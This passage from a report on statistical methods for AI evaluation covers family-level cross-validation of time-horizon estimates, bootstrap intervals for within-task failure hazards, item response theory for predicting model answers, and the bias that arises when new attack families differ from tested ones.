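Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, an effect shared by its family, and an effect specific to the task. To predict success on a task from a new family, they average over the possible values of both effects. For a task from a known family, they could estimate the shared effect from the family's other tasks, so the prediction would be more certain.

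In group k-fold cross-validation, with each task family kept whole within one of five folds, two new models had better point estimates than the baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 measures of accuracy. The main reason is that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while in the baseline, difficulty rises steadily with task length. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

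Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. Resampling families shows how much the result depends on which families the suite contains, but every resample uses the same curve shape. If that shape is wrong, the interval is centred on the wrong value.

The data also show that repeated runs of a system on the same task add little information. All runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the baseline's predictions.

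Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used the same data to ask whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls as a task goes on. Zhao computed intervals from 1,000 resamples of families, with tasks weighted by 1/√(family size). In the newer data release, the intervals for nine of the ten most capable models were evidence against a constant or falling risk, given the study's assumptions. The count was six when all tasks had equal weight, and zero when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timing people rather than from estimates.

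Fewer tasks make the intervals wider, so the last result doesn't refute the first. But two defensible choices, the weights and the selection of tasks, changed the conclusion for several models, and no single interval reflects that. In the older release, some models were tested on as few as five families, too few for a reliable bootstrap.

### Predicting answers to unseen questions

The methods so far treat a new family as a random draw and use nothing else about it. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, tries to do better by predicting individual answers. In its common form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

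1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the item's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Newer versions give each model several abilities instead of one.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. For models left out of the fitting, they chose a few informative items one at a time and used the answers to predict scores on 112 other tasks. After only 16 items, the average error was below 7 percentage points.

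However, those 112 tasks were new only to the models under test. The other 55 models had already answered them, and the method estimated the difficulty of every item from those answers. An evaluator could use the method to estimate quickly how a new model would do on known attack families, but it would have no difficulty estimates for a family that nobody has yet run on any model.

The researchers also chose the held-out tasks at random, and the 163 tasks come from only 27 benchmarks, so a held-out task could closely resemble some of the tasks used for prediction. An average error of 7 points is acceptable for a maths score but too large for a safety score when the question is whether a model fails 1% or 5% of the time.

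In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) address the harder problem of questions that no model has answered, by predicting a question's relevant features from an embedding of its text. They tested this on 11 groups of questions, called scenarios, such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, and reported two kinds of AUC. One measures how well the method predicts which models will answer a given question correctly, and the other measures how well it predicts which questions a given model will answer correctly.

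Both were high when the training and test questions came from the same scenario. When the scenarios differed, the first kind held up in some cases, probably because a model that is strong in one subject tends to be strong in others, but the second kind fell much closer to chance. A safety evaluator mostly needs the second kind, to find the requests on which a particular model will fail.

Even these figures overstate typical performance, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of each set of AUCs, which only the best tenth of models or questions exceed. Within a scenario, they split the questions into folds and don't report keeping near-duplicates together, so some of the success there may come from testing on rewordings of training questions. AUC also measures only ranking, so a method could rank questions perfectly and still predict a 2% failure rate where the true rate is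 20%.

Item response models can therefore save a lot of testing on familiar material, but there is little evidence so far that they can replace testing on a new task family. None of these experiments predicted whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

### Families from another population

All of these methods assume that new families can be treated as random draws from the same population as the old ones. Miller's super-population is hypothetical, and nobody samples attack families at random from a complete list. Researchers test the families they know about, developers train against those same families, and attackers then look for families where the training fails. New attack families will therefore probably be harder than the tested ones, and testing more of the known families would narrow the error bar without correcting this bias.

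The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues designed their safety tasks to provoke violations, and note that violation rates on everyday tasks could differ. The direction of the bias is unknown for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the same relation between human time and difficulty as the existing ones.

An evaluator can partly check the assumption by sorting the families by date. Suppose 20 families were public before a model's safety training ended, and 10 appeared later. If all 30 come from one population, the chance that the three lowest scores all belong to later families is (10 × 9 × 8)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 3%. If they do, the evaluator should forecast scores on new attacks from the 10 later families alone, with a wide error bar because there are only 10 clusters.
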